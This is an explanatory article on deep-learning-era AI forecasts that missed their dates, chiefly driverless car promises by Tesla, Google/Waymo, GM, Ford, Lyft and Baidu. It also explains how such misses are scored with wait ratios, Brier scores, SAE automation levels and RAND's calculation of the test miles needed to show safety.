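# AI forecasts of the deep learning era that came too early: driverless cars, robots and professions

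## What makes an AI forecast too early, and how is the error measured?

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence name a year, and a good number of those years have passed without the event since about 2012, when deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data) began to beat older methods. In April 2019 Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, told investors that by the next year the company would have a million cars on the road that could drive without anyone paying attention. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed counting the Tesla taxis that would be carrying paying passengers on ordinary streets, with no safety driver, on 31 December 2020, and correctly predicted zero. Tesla did not open a taxi service until 2025, in Austin, and Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, put the original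 fleet at 30 cars, each with a Tesla safety person in the front passenger seat. By December 2026 Tesla was running some taxis without pedals or a steering wheel in Austin and Dallas, and according to Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, the company put its robotaxis' total at ten million miles, equivalent to ten miles for each of the million cars Musk had forecast.

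People draw on this record in larger debates, above all about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level ability across the board. In 2019 Brooks argued that an AGI should be able to drive a car, so it must be at least as far off as driverless cars, which Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's driverless car project, expected to take 30 to 50 years. Others point to forecasts that were too cautious. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated when AI developers would have enough computing power for AGI, put the date about twenty years too late. The dispute continues, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, describes how many experts went from doubting in 2025 that AGI would arrive soon to predicting an imminent "intelligence explosion" in early 2026.

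A forecast is too early if its date passes before the event happens, and too late if the event happens before that date. Some writers call these misses optimistic and pessimistic, or bullish and bearish, but "optimistic" doesn't suit a forecast of something bad, such as truck drivers losing their jobs.

### Capability, deployment and displacement

The forecast "Robots will pick strawberries by 2021" could be about capability, deployment or displacement. Capability is what a system can do in a test or demonstration. Deployment is regular use by paying customers or in ordinary work. Displacement is a fall in the number of people employed in an occupation because machines do its work.

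Suppose an engineer made this forecast in 2016. In 2021 a robot in a university greenhouse picks a tray of berries as fast as a person and bruises no more of them, so the engineer was right about capability. But no farm will rent the robot, because it jams in wet leaves and somebody has to stand by to free it. The first growers sign up in 2025, so the forecast was four years too early about deployment. In 2026 farms still employ as many pickers as in 2016, because cheaper picking led growers to plant more. As a forecast of displacement, it has failed so far and may never come true.

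Brooks similarly argues in the 2026 scorecard that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the wider economy move at different speeds, and that people go wrong when they assume one speed for all of them. Brooks's own argument about AGI is open to the same criticism, because AGI is a capability and the argument bases its lower limit for AGI on Urmson's "30 to 50 years" for driverless cars. In a fuller version that a reader quoted beneath Brooks's post, this was the time the cars would take to "phase in" after small-scale deployments within five years. Brooks answered that the early cars would work only in limited places, and that Urmson's long range was for cars that can go anywhere. If Urmson was describing a rollout, the range is weak evidence of when a machine will first be able to drive, and can't set a lower limit on AGI.

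### Promises, remarks, medians and probabilities

Forecasts also differ in how firmly their makers committed to them. Musk's statement was a company's promise to investors. He gains if they believe it, and he gave no probability. It is fair to hold the company to the date, but a missed promise is weak evidence about what Tesla's engineers expected.

A researcher's remark is an even looser forecast. In October 2015 Urmson told reporters about his 12-year-old son and said, "My goal is for him not to need a driver's license." Fortune (2015) read this as a four-year timeline, since Californians can get a licence at 16. But someone can have a goal and still think they will probably reach it late.

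Surveys give a firmer forecast, usually the median, or middle, answer of a group. A 2016 survey asked machine learning researchers when it would be "feasible" for AI to fold laundry as well as a human (Levermore, 2023). The median answers were 2 years for a 10% chance, 5.5 years for a 50% chance and 10 years for a 90% chance. The question was only about capability, since a task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

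The most useful forecasts are scored probabilities. A forecaster assigns a probability to an answer to a question with fixed terms and a closing date, and someone later marks the answer. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed a survey of such forecasts about AI progress in 2025. About half of the survey's questions were about results on benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) related to AI research.

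By February 2023 the 50% date for laundry had passed, and in Levermore's judgement no machine had met the standard. The forecast was too early in the plain sense given above, but it was not necessarily a mistake, because anyone who gives even odds should expect half of such dates to pass without the event. A forecaster whose events always happened by their 50% dates would be setting those dates too late. Error shows only across many forecasts. Of twenty events that each had a 50% chance, about ten should happen. If only three do, the forecasts very probably ran too early, because chance alone would yield three or fewer roughly once in 800 tries. That figure assumes that the events are independent, but AI milestones are not. A single advance in method can bring several within reach at once, and its absence can hold them all back, so twenty misses may provide only a handful of separate pieces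 of evidence.

### The ratio of actual to predicted wait

For a forecast that names a date, the simplest measure divides the wait that occurred by the wait that the forecaster predicted:

wait ratio = (date of event − date of forecast) ÷ (predicted date − date of forecast)

A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too early. If the ratio is below 1, the event happened before the forecast date, so the forecast was too late, unless it said "within" a number of years, in which case it came true.

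When California's governor signed a law on driverless cars on 25 September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that one could "count on one hand the number of years" before people would be able to experience the technology, according to the Mountain View Voice (2012). He was predicting a wait of at most five years. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened its fully driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix on 8 October 2020 (Waymo, 2020). The actual wait was eight years, so the ratio of actual to predicted wait is 8 ÷ 5, or 1.6.

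The ratio is easy to calculate, but it depends on the wording of the forecast and the event counted as its outcome. Chea (2012), in *California governor signs driverless cars bill*, reported from the same event that Brin predicted commercially available cars within a decade. That wording gives a ratio of 0.8, and Brin was right with two years to spare. The Los Angeles Times' *Brown signs bill regulating self-driving cars in California* has a third version, closer to a claim about capability, in which the cars could be functional and safe for public streets within "a handful of years". In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode through Austin in what Waymo calls the world's first self-driving ride on public roads. If one passenger counts as "people" in the "one hand" remark, the wait was three years and the ratio 0.6. A ratio of 1.6 still seems the fairest reading of that remark, because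 Brin was also talking that day about access for the general public. Anyone who quotes a ratio should also give the wording and the event used to calculate it.

Short predicted waits also inflate the ratio of actual to predicted wait. An event forecast for next year that takes three years has a ratio of 3 and is two years late, while one forecast for twenty years ahead that takes thirty has a ratio of 1.5 and is ten years late. Reporting the delay in years as well helps.

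When the predicted event has not happened, the ratio has no final value, but the time elapsed sets a minimum. Musk's promise of April 2019 allowed about 20 months, to the end of 2020. If investors took it to mean a million driverless taxis, they had waited nearly 92 months by December 2026, so the ratio is at least 4.5 and still rising. Leaving out such unfinished cases, which statisticians call censored, would drop some of the worst misses from any average. AGI has not arrived either, so the verdict that Cotra's forecast was "twenty years too late" compares it with a newer expectation, which could also be wrong.

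Some forecasts describe a whole curve, so a scorer can compare actual progress with the forecast pace before the end date. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* does this for *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of AI progress from 2025 through 2027. One of its measures is the length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. On this measure, progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group first published, which contained an error. Pace is the inverse of the wait ratio, so a pace of 0.66, if it lasted, would give a wait ratio of about 1.5.

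### The Brier score

The wait ratio takes no account of confidence. A forecaster who called an event certain by 2020 and one who called it slightly likelier than not get the same mark. The Brier score corrects this for forecasts that state probabilities. It is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

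Suppose someone makes three forecasts for the end of a year.

| Stated probability | Did it happen? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes (1) | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 60% | No (0) | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| 20% | No (0) | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The three squared gaps add up to 0.41, which gives an average score of about 0.14. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 100% to everything that happens and 0% to everything that doesn't scores 0. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, since each gap is one half, so a forecaster with a higher score would have done better by answering 50% to every question. Picking probabilities at random between 0 and 100% scores 0.33 on average, because the mean of the square of a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1 is one third.

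A Brier score does not show whether a forecaster expected too much or too little, since both errors can produce the same score. Comparing the sum of the probabilities with the number of events that happened can help. The forecaster in the table expected 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.7 events and only one happened, which suggests the forecasts were too early, though three are far too few to be sure. Levermore used another method on the 2016 survey, rescoring the answers as if every predicted wait had been 1.5 times longer or shorter, and both changes made the score worse.

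The score is of little use for promises and remarks that come without a probability. Musk gave no probability for his million cars, so the result would depend mostly on the scorer's guess at how confident he was. The squared gap would be 1, the worst possible, if the scorer treated the forecast as a certainty, but 0.36 if the scorer treated it as a 60% chance.

### What counts as self-driving

Both measures require a yes-or-no judgment, which for cars depends on how the terms are defined. The usual definitions come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that this engineers' association first issued in 2014, two years after Brin spoke. It defines six levels, from 0 to 5, which the US Department of Transportation has adopted, according to the American standards institute, ANSI (2018). At Level 3, the car drives,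 but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the car does all the driving and no one has to be ready to take over. If something fails, the car brings itself to a safe state, such as a stop at the roadside. Level 4 cars drive themselves only within set limits of place, weather, speed or time of day. Level 5 removes those limits, so the car can go wherever a typically skilled driver reasonably could.

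A forecast of "Level 4 by 2020" is therefore of little use unless it specifies the conditions in which the car will drive itself. SAE International points out that driverless shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades. The manufacturer assigns a car's level based on what the system's designers intended, and no test determines it.

Remote assistance, in which people at a distance advise or instruct a stuck car, is harder to classify. Brooks argues that taxis that call on remote staff fall short of Level 4. But one of the standard's own examples of Level 4 is a car that stops at unexpected roadworks, receives a new path from a remote worker and then drives on by itself. The car would drop to Level 3 only if it depended on a remote person to take over the driving in an emergency. Brooks has a stronger case that these taxis fall short of what the public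 was originally led to expect, which was a family car that took its owner anywhere without help. "Self-driving" now mostly means a taxi service. SAE International advises against using the word because some people use it for a car with no driver present and others for one that automates any part of the driving.

That drift can make a failed forecast count as correct. A hypothetical 2015 forecast of "self-driving cars by the end of 2020" would have failed if it meant family cars, but if it meant taxis that the public could hail, it would have come true weeks before the deadline, though only within Waymo's Phoenix service area, which Carscoops puts at about 50 square miles.

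The same drift can turn a hit into a miss. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. By January 2025 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that, Brooks conceded, looked and felt like one. If it counts, the forecast was about eight years too late. Brooks does not count it, because it relies on remote staff and limits where passengers can stop, and has created a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that arrive in a different form than people expected. But in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in mid-2026, Brooks agreed to count taxis with remote operators towards a separate forecast, that fifty large US cities would not have such services before 2028. This made the 2028 forecast easier to refute. Applying the same rule to the 2032 forecast would remove Brooks's main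 reason for not calling it a miss.

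## What was promised for driverless cars, and when did they arrive?

Between 2013 and 2018, carmakers, technology companies and ride-hailing firms predicted when driverless cars would arrive. Most of the dates they gave were between 2018 and 2022. The table lists eight of those forecasts and one from the press. Elon Musk made so many forecasts that his are in a separate table below.

| Who said it, and where | When | Claim | Due | Outcome |
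|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, press release | August 2013 | "multiple, commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles" | 2020 | No car on sale in early 2020 could drive itself without human help |
| Chris Urmson of Google, TED talk | March 2015 | Urmson's 11-year-old son will not get a driving licence | Autumn 2019 | Driverless rides for the general public began in Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Business Insider, market analysis | 2016 | 10 million cars with self-driving features by 2020, fully autonomous cars from 2019 | 2020 and 2019 | The first part came true on its own definition, the second did not |
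| Ford, press release | August 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous vehicle for ride sharing" | 2021 | Ford put the launch back to 2022 and never made it |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, post on Medium | September 2016 | "a fully autonomous fleet of cars will provide the majority of Lyft rides" | September 2021 | Had not happened by December 2026 |
| Jennifer Li of Baidu, conference in Hong Kong | September 2016 | A driverless car "commercialized in three years, and mass production in five years" | 2019 and 2021 | Paid rides with nobody at the wheel began in 2022 |
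| Dan Ammann of General Motors (GM), investor call | November 2017 | Ready to deploy "in large scale, in the most complex environments" | 2019 | GM's Cruise missed 2019, later ran taxis in several cities and closed in 2024 |
| Waymo and Jaguar Land Rover, joint announcement | March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for about a million trips a day | About 2022 | Waymo had about 3,800 taxis of all makes in September 2026 |
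| Robin Li of Baidu, to reporters in Beijing | March 2018 | Driverless cars on China's roads in three to five years | 2021 to 2023 | Came true in 2022, in parts of two cities |

### What the speakers first said

Several of these speakers hedged, but people who repeated their forecasts left the hedges out. In *How a driverless car sees the road*, Urmson told a TED audience that it was "hard to say" how soon the cars would come out "because it's a really complicated problem". He then said that his elder son was four and a half years away from getting a driving licence, and made an early version of the promise: "My team and I are committed to making sure that doesn't happen."

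Waymo's figure of a million trips a day began as a statement about capacity. Waymo said in *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018) that it would add "up to 20,000" of Jaguar's electric I-PACE cars "in the next few years", enough for about a million trips in a typical day. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) expected the cars to join the driverless fleet from 2020, with up to 20,000 built in the first two years of production, and called the million trips "potential". GearBrain's *We're halfway through 2020, so where is my self-driving car?* (2020) reported the figure as the number of trips the fleet would make. With 20,000 cars, a million trips a day means 50 per car, or about two an hour around the clock, so the figure was close to the most the fleet could provide.

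According to Brooks, Waymo had 1,500 Jaguars in May 2025, had stopped taking deliveries from the carmaker, and was building 2,000 more with the supplier Magna. Those 3,500 cars would be about a sixth of the 20,000 promised.

In CGTN's *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US in 2019*, Ammann, then GM's president, told investors that the company would be ready in 2019 "if we continue on our current rate of change", and that safety would decide when the driver came out of the car. Two days earlier, reporters had watched GM's test cars falter at double-parked cars and traffic cones. Six weeks after Ammann spoke, GM asked the federal government to let it deploy cars with no steering wheel or pedals, and Korosec (2018), in *GM Wants to Launch a Self-Driving Car Without a Steering Wheel*, gave the date without Ammann's condition. In July 2019 GM's driverless division, Cruise, postponed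 the launch. Other companies had planned on the same timetable. Uber intended to buy up to 24,000 self-driving Volvos between 2019 and 2021, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell its driverless division.

In a press release printed by Electrek (2016), Ford announced a Level 4 car for 2021. By 2019 Jim Hackett, then Ford's chief executive, was admitting that "we overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles", as Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?* reported. Bryan Salesky, who ran Argo AI, the firm developing Ford's system, said the car would work in only one area of a city, would have a capped top speed and would not be for sale. These restrictions were technically consistent with the press release, since Level 4 cars always have limits on where or when they can drive themselves, and Ford had offered this one only for ride sharing. In April 2020, with the pandemic halting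 tests, Ford postponed the launch to 2022, and in October 2022 it closed Argo AI.

Zimmer, Lyft's co-founder and president, made the forecast in the table without hedging, in a long Medium post that IBTimes UK's *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars* quoted at the time. Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016) lists Zimmer's stages: driverless cars on fixed routes as early as 2017, cars on changeable routes at under 25 miles per hour from 2018, most rides within five years and all rides within ten. Zimmer also expected private car ownership to end in large cities by 2025. The ten years ended in September 2026, and human drivers still carry most of Lyft's passengers. A Lyft slide deck by Castor repeated "within five years" without a starting date, so the deadline moved later with each new audience.

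Baidu, the Chinese search company, also let its deadline slip. According to Gizmodo Australia, Wang Jin, who ran its driverless unit, promised in 2015 that the cars would be on sale to Chinese consumers by 2020. DirectIndustry's *Baidu to Launch Self-Driving Cars, Buses by 2020* describes the plan as an autonomous bus within three years and mass production within five. In September 2016 Jennifer Li, Baidu's finance chief, was still giving the same intervals. Fortune (2016) took this to mean the original dates of 2018 and 2020, but counting from the day Li spoke gives 2019 and 2021. By November the company was aiming for mass production in 2021, a year later than first planned, according to China Daily's *Baidu reveals auto-car time frame* (2016).

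*China to see driverless cars in '3-5 years'*, a news report of March 2018, gives the three-to-five-year forecast of Baidu's founder, Robin Li. It also reports that China's information technology minister had said eight to ten years because of security constraints. In August 2022, Baidu began charging for rides in cars with nobody at the wheel in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing. If these count as driverless cars on China's roads, Li was right and the minister's forecast was too late.

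Whether the remaining two forecasts in the table came true depends on how their terms are defined. Nissan (2013) called its product "Autonomous Drive" and said it would mean "less input from the driver", which could describe cruise control. But in the same press release it offered old and disabled people "true independence and mobility", which only a car that needs no driver can give them. Hagerty's *Self-driving cars seem further away than ever* (2020) reported that no car on the market could drive itself without human interaction.

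Hagerty also unfairly compared that zero with the 10 million cars that Business Insider had forecast. As The Drive's *Study Claims 10 Million Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road* explained, Business Insider was counting cars anywhere in the world that could accelerate, brake and steer "with limited or no driver interaction". That includes Level 2 cars, which control their speed and steering while the driver watches the road. Canalys' *Level 2 autonomous driving Q4 2020 and full year 2020* put sales of cars with Level 2 features at 11.2 million in 2020 alone. So the forecast came true, but Hagerty repeated it as a forecast about cars on "America's roads" and didn't mention partial automation. Business Insider was wrong, however, in forecasting that the first car able to handle a whole journey without any input would arrive in 2019.

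Honda set a modest target and nearly met it. In 2017 it expected to have a Level 3 car on the market by 2020. Its Level 3 saloon, the Legend, went on sale in March 2021, which Gizmodo Australia described as only three months late.

### Musk's forecasts, 2015 to 2026

Musk has forecast driverless Teslas in almost every year since 2015, usually for the same year or the next. Electrek's *Musk says Tesla unsupervised FSD will be ‘widespread’ in the US* lists most of these forecasts, up to May 2026. FSD, or "Full Self-Driving", is Tesla's name for software that drives while the owner supervises, and "unsupervised" FSD would need nobody watching. BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) reports his forecast for half the US population.

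| When | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | "Complete autonomy" within two years | 2017 | Missed |
| 2016 | A fully autonomous drive from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla never made the drive |
| 2017 | California to New York with "no controls touched" | November or December 2017 | Tesla never made the drive |
| 2018 | A cross-country drive in three to six months | 2018 or early 2019 | Tesla never made the drive |
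| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | None in 2020 |
| 2020 | "Basic functionality for level 5 autonomy" | End of 2020 | Missed |
| January 2025 | Launch of unsupervised FSD | June 2025 | A taxi service opened in Austin with a safety monitor in each car |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis available to half the US population | End of 2025 | A small pilot service |
| April 2026 | Unsupervised FSD in customers' own cars | Late 2026 "at the earliest" | Not yet due |
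| May 2026 | Unsupervised FSD "probably" widespread in the US | End of 2026 | Service in a handful of cities in July 2026 |

Elon Musk's promise of a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 came with a caveat about regulators. *Elon Musk promises fleet of 1 million Tesla ‘robotaxis’ in 2020* quotes him as saying that the cars would not operate "in all jurisdictions", since Tesla wouldn't have approval everywhere. He expressed no such doubt about the technology or the number, saying "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road".

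Over the years the target changed from a car that any customer could own to a taxi that Tesla runs in chosen areas. This was much easier, but Tesla still missed the dates. It first ran taxis with no employee inside in early 2026, and in May it had about 30 of them across Austin, Dallas and Houston. Electrek also notes that in January Musk raised the driving data needed for safe unsupervised driving from 6 billion miles to 10 billion. In April, less than a month before the forecast of "widespread" use, Musk said that complex intersections, bad road markings and weather were slowing the version for customers' own cars.

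Musk's missed forecasts are far from independent, because he made them all about one system. He also had the same incentive each time, since investors value Tesla largely on the prospect of robotaxis and humanoid robots. In July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg, its shares traded at more than 166 times forecast earnings. Still, for a decade, missed dates did not make Musk's next forecast much more cautious. The tone changed on an earnings call in July 2026, when Musk and other executives talked about the particular difficulties of each city, and the shares fell by almost 10%.

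### How late three of the promises were

Of the three forecasts below, only Urmson's has come true on a natural reading. In his March 2015 talk, Urmson allowed 54 months. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the general public after 67 months, which gives a wait ratio of 67 ÷ 54, or about 1.2. Brooks dates Waymo's announcement of driverless service along the whole corridor from San Francisco to San Jose to November 2025, 128 months after the talk. For a teenager near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, the ratio is therefore about 2.4. Urmson's own son would have been about 22 by then.

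Ammann's forecast of November 2017 gave GM about 25 months, to the end of 2019. Cruise was running taxis in San Francisco and several other cities before it suspended them in late 2023, some 71 months after the forecast. If those services count as "in large scale", which is a generous description, the ratio of actual to forecast time is at most 2.8. It can't be exact because Cruise expanded in steps. On a stricter reading, the promise was never fulfilled, since GM then closed the division.

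The five years in Zimmer's forecast ended in September 2021, and it had not come true by December 2026, almost 123 months after it was made. The case is therefore censored, and the ratio of actual to forecast time is at least 2.0.

| Promise | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urmson, judged by Phoenix | 54 months | 67 months | 1.2 |
| Ammann, judged by Cruise in several cities | 25 months | At most 71 months | At most 2.8 |
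| Zimmer, majority of Lyft rides | 60 months | More than 122 months | At least 2.0 |

Measured in years, the order is different, with Urmson's forecast about one year early, Ammann's nearly four and Zimmer's at least five. Zimmer's was the hardest to meet because it required driverless cars to provide more rides than human drivers across a national network. Urmson's and Ammann's required only a service that worked somewhere.

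### Brooks's list of executive predictions

The most quoted count of these failures is Brooks's, which uses a 2017 list of 20 predictions by major executives about self-driving cars. In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks reported that 18 of the 20 had named a year no later than 2025, and that none of those 18 had come true, on time or late. He also marked the predictions he had noticed executives retracting.

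The forecasts with the earliest target dates missed them under almost any definition of a driverless car's arrival. Before October 2020 no company in the US offered driverless rides to the general public. Waymo's more limited service in July 2020 is weak grounds for calling a forecast correct. It carried paying passengers with nobody at the wheel in about half of a 100-square-mile area of Phoenix, but GearBrain reported that the passengers were volunteers who had signed non-disclosure agreements, and that a chase car followed each taxi with an engineer ready to take over.

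Whether driverless taxis have arrived depends on the definition. By January 2026, people in five US cities could hail a Waymo with no one in the driver's seat. Brooks does not count these cars as driverless because they receive remote assistance, but the engineers' standard allows that at Level 4. By that standard, predictions of Level 4 taxis had come true, though late. A family car that drives itself anywhere had still not arrived by any definition.

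Brooks has good evidence that human help matters in practice. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends staff a request to confirm that the way is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them, so stationary taxis blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 a time for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. The companies don't publish how often remote staff step in. Brooks repeats a common belief that it is once every few miles, but gives no source. The cars plainly drive themselves between requests, but the cost of this help matters a great deal to whether the business can make a profit.

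The list is also a poor guide to how often executives are wrong in general, because its 20 predictions are not a random sample. Brooks presents it as a reminder of how strong the hype was.

### What arrived, and when

Pessimism about driverless cars was strongest just before they became available to the public. In July 2020 GearBrain wrote that there was no sign of a completely self-driving car coming "any time soon", and three months later Waymo opened its Phoenix service to everyone. In 2019 Autocar had suggested that robotaxis might be 10 to 20 years away for people outside Phoenix, but they reached residents of several other American cities in about five.

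Cruise was the first company to run a regular service in the centre of a major US city, San Francisco, with an app that anyone could download. In 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise taxi then dragged the pedestrian for tens of feet. Brooks describes the company as "not entirely forthcoming" about its safety problems. GM suspended the service in late 2023 and disbanded Cruise in December 2024. People now drive former Cruise cars around the San Francisco Bay Area, and Brooks thinks GM is using the cars to gather data.

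Waymo has led the US market since then. It provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before (Hong 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). In February 2026 it was providing over 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, and it aimed to reach a million a week by the end of the year. In 2018 it had said that its Jaguars could provide a million a day, seven times that target.

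Waymo may have come close to the weekly target by the autumn. In *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, Herger (2026) estimates that the whole fleet gave about 4 million rides a month, or roughly 920,000 a week, by scaling up from 1.4 million a month in the San Francisco Bay Area. This assumes that a taxi in Phoenix or Atlanta is as busy as one in San Francisco. Waymo has its largest fleet in San Francisco, and demand may well be higher there, so the true number was probably lower.

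The figures for Waymo's fleet are firmer. Brooks cites an estimate of 1,836 cars in five cities in August 2025. Herger, drawing on Bloomberg, gives at least 3,800 in September 2026, including more than 1,200 in the Bay Area, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix. The newest cities had only dozens each. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa had brought the total to 14 cities, and Hong counted 15 by the end of October. Waymo had said in February that it would expand to more than 20 additional cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo. By late October it had added about nine, so it was behind on that promise too.

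Tesla's robotaxi service is far smaller than Waymo's. In July 2026 Tesla reported that paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles in its robotaxis, including 380,000 without a safety monitor in the car. Waymo had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March. Tesla's figure of ten million miles by December may not be comparable with its July figure, which covered only paid travel. BNN Bloomberg reports that Tesla's service often covers only the outlying parts of a city. A large share of residents may therefore be unable to use it.

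Amazon's Zoox has gone furthest in redesigning the car, leaving out the steering wheel and all other driver controls. In January 2026 it was giving free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, but only to people who had applied to the company. Brooks put Zoox about two years behind Waymo.

In China, Baidu reported that its Apollo Go service exceeded 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. That is more than half of Waymo's figure for the following February, so accounts that cover only the American services omit a large part of the industry.

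### The size of the business

Waymo's 400,000 rides a week come to about 21 million a year. Lyft, whose president expected driverless cars to provide most of its rides by 2021, reported 828 million rides in 2024, about forty times as many. Uber reported 11.3 billion trips worldwide that year, including deliveries. If Herger's estimate is right, Waymo's rides had reached about 6% of Lyft's 2024 total by September 2026.

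The companies had also promised profits. At the November 2017 investor event, GM's finance chief, Chuck Stevens, said that a robotaxi business could be "potentially bigger than our current core business, with better margins". GM thought it could cut the cost of a ride from about $2.50 a mile to below $1 by 2025, for a margin of 20 to 30%, according to CGTN, but the company had left the robotaxi business by then.

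Waymo is still spending heavily to grow. It raised $16 billion in February 2026 and took out its first loan, of $5 billion, in October. Waymo's own loss is not public because its parent, Alphabet, combines its results with those of other businesses in a division named Other Bets. Hong reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the division had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, or about $5.50 for every dollar of revenue. Its operating loss a year earlier was $1.43 billion.

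## Why did driverless cars take longer than their makers said?

A demonstration tests a car only on the situations that come up during it, and most of those are ordinary. American drivers have about one reported crash for every 530,000 miles they drive, and one death for every 92 million. A driverless car that crashed once every 20,000 miles, about 26 times as often as those drivers, would still complete a 1,000-mile demonstration without a crash 95% of the time. A faultless ride for investors is therefore very weak evidence that thousands of such cars would be safe.

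Engineers also learn the ordinary situations first. A test fleet might, for example, meet roadworks every 10 miles, a dead traffic light every 10,000 miles, and a pedestrian whom another car has knocked into its path every 10 million miles. In a million miles of testing, it would meet roadworks 100,000 times and dead lights 100 times, but there is a 90% chance that it would never meet the pedestrian. Mistakes per mile fall quickly while engineers work on the common problems, and anyone who extends that trend will forecast a finished car within a few years. Progress then slows, because the remaining faults are so rare that finding each one takes a great deal of driving. Rare events are also so varied that a large fleet will keep meeting some of them.

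In 2023 an article in The Conversation said the technology was about 80% developed and the last 20% would be increasingly difficult. It is unclear what these percentages measure. The article listed weather, wildlife and highway construction as unsolved problems, and one of these led Waymo to stop driving on freeways in 2026.

### How many miles would prove a car safe?

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the policy research institute RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how much driving it would take to prove that a car was safe. The US death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, and they worked out how far driverless cars would have to go without a death before a developer could be 95% confident that their death rate was no higher.

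If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of completing n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. The developer needs n to be so large that cars as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles cars with some failures would have to drive for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting that they were 20% better than human drivers.

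| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if the cars have no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| 20% better than human drivers, with failures | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

At the time, Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009, almost always with a trained operator at the wheel. Human drivers would have caused about one reported injury and 0.014 deaths over that distance, so it was too short to show whether the cars were better or worse at avoiding either. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

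Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that gathering the evidence would take six weeks with 10,000 cars. A developer could therefore get the evidence quickly only by first putting thousands of cars on the road, the step the evidence was supposed to justify. In November 2017, GM forecast that it would reach large-scale service within 25 months, which left little time to build up a fleet in stages.

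Kalra and Paddock recommended adding simulation, tests of particular scenarios and pilot services to road testing. Some commentators nevertheless took the RAND result to mean that nobody could ever test a driverless car. The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* objected that RAND had claimed only that road testing would not be enough. It also noted that a car ten times better than human drivers would need far fewer miles to prove it, though it said the first cars would probably not be that good.

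### Has Waymo passed the test?

Fraga (2026) reported in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* that Waymo had passed 300 million autonomous miles by October 2026. That is more than 275 million, but it does not settle whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

The lower figure holds only if there have been no deaths, whoever was at fault. Waymo's published comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries, and its figures imply about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone up to June 2026. If one of them was fatal, the same statistical method would require about 435 million miles.

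The benchmark of 1.09 also covers every kind of vehicle, including motorcycles, on every kind of road in the country. Waymo has driven mainly on city streets in a few warm metropolitan areas, and its safety data include little or no driving in snow. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard in the third quarter of 2026. Empty cars lower the death rate without any improvement in the driving, because they have no occupants who could be killed.

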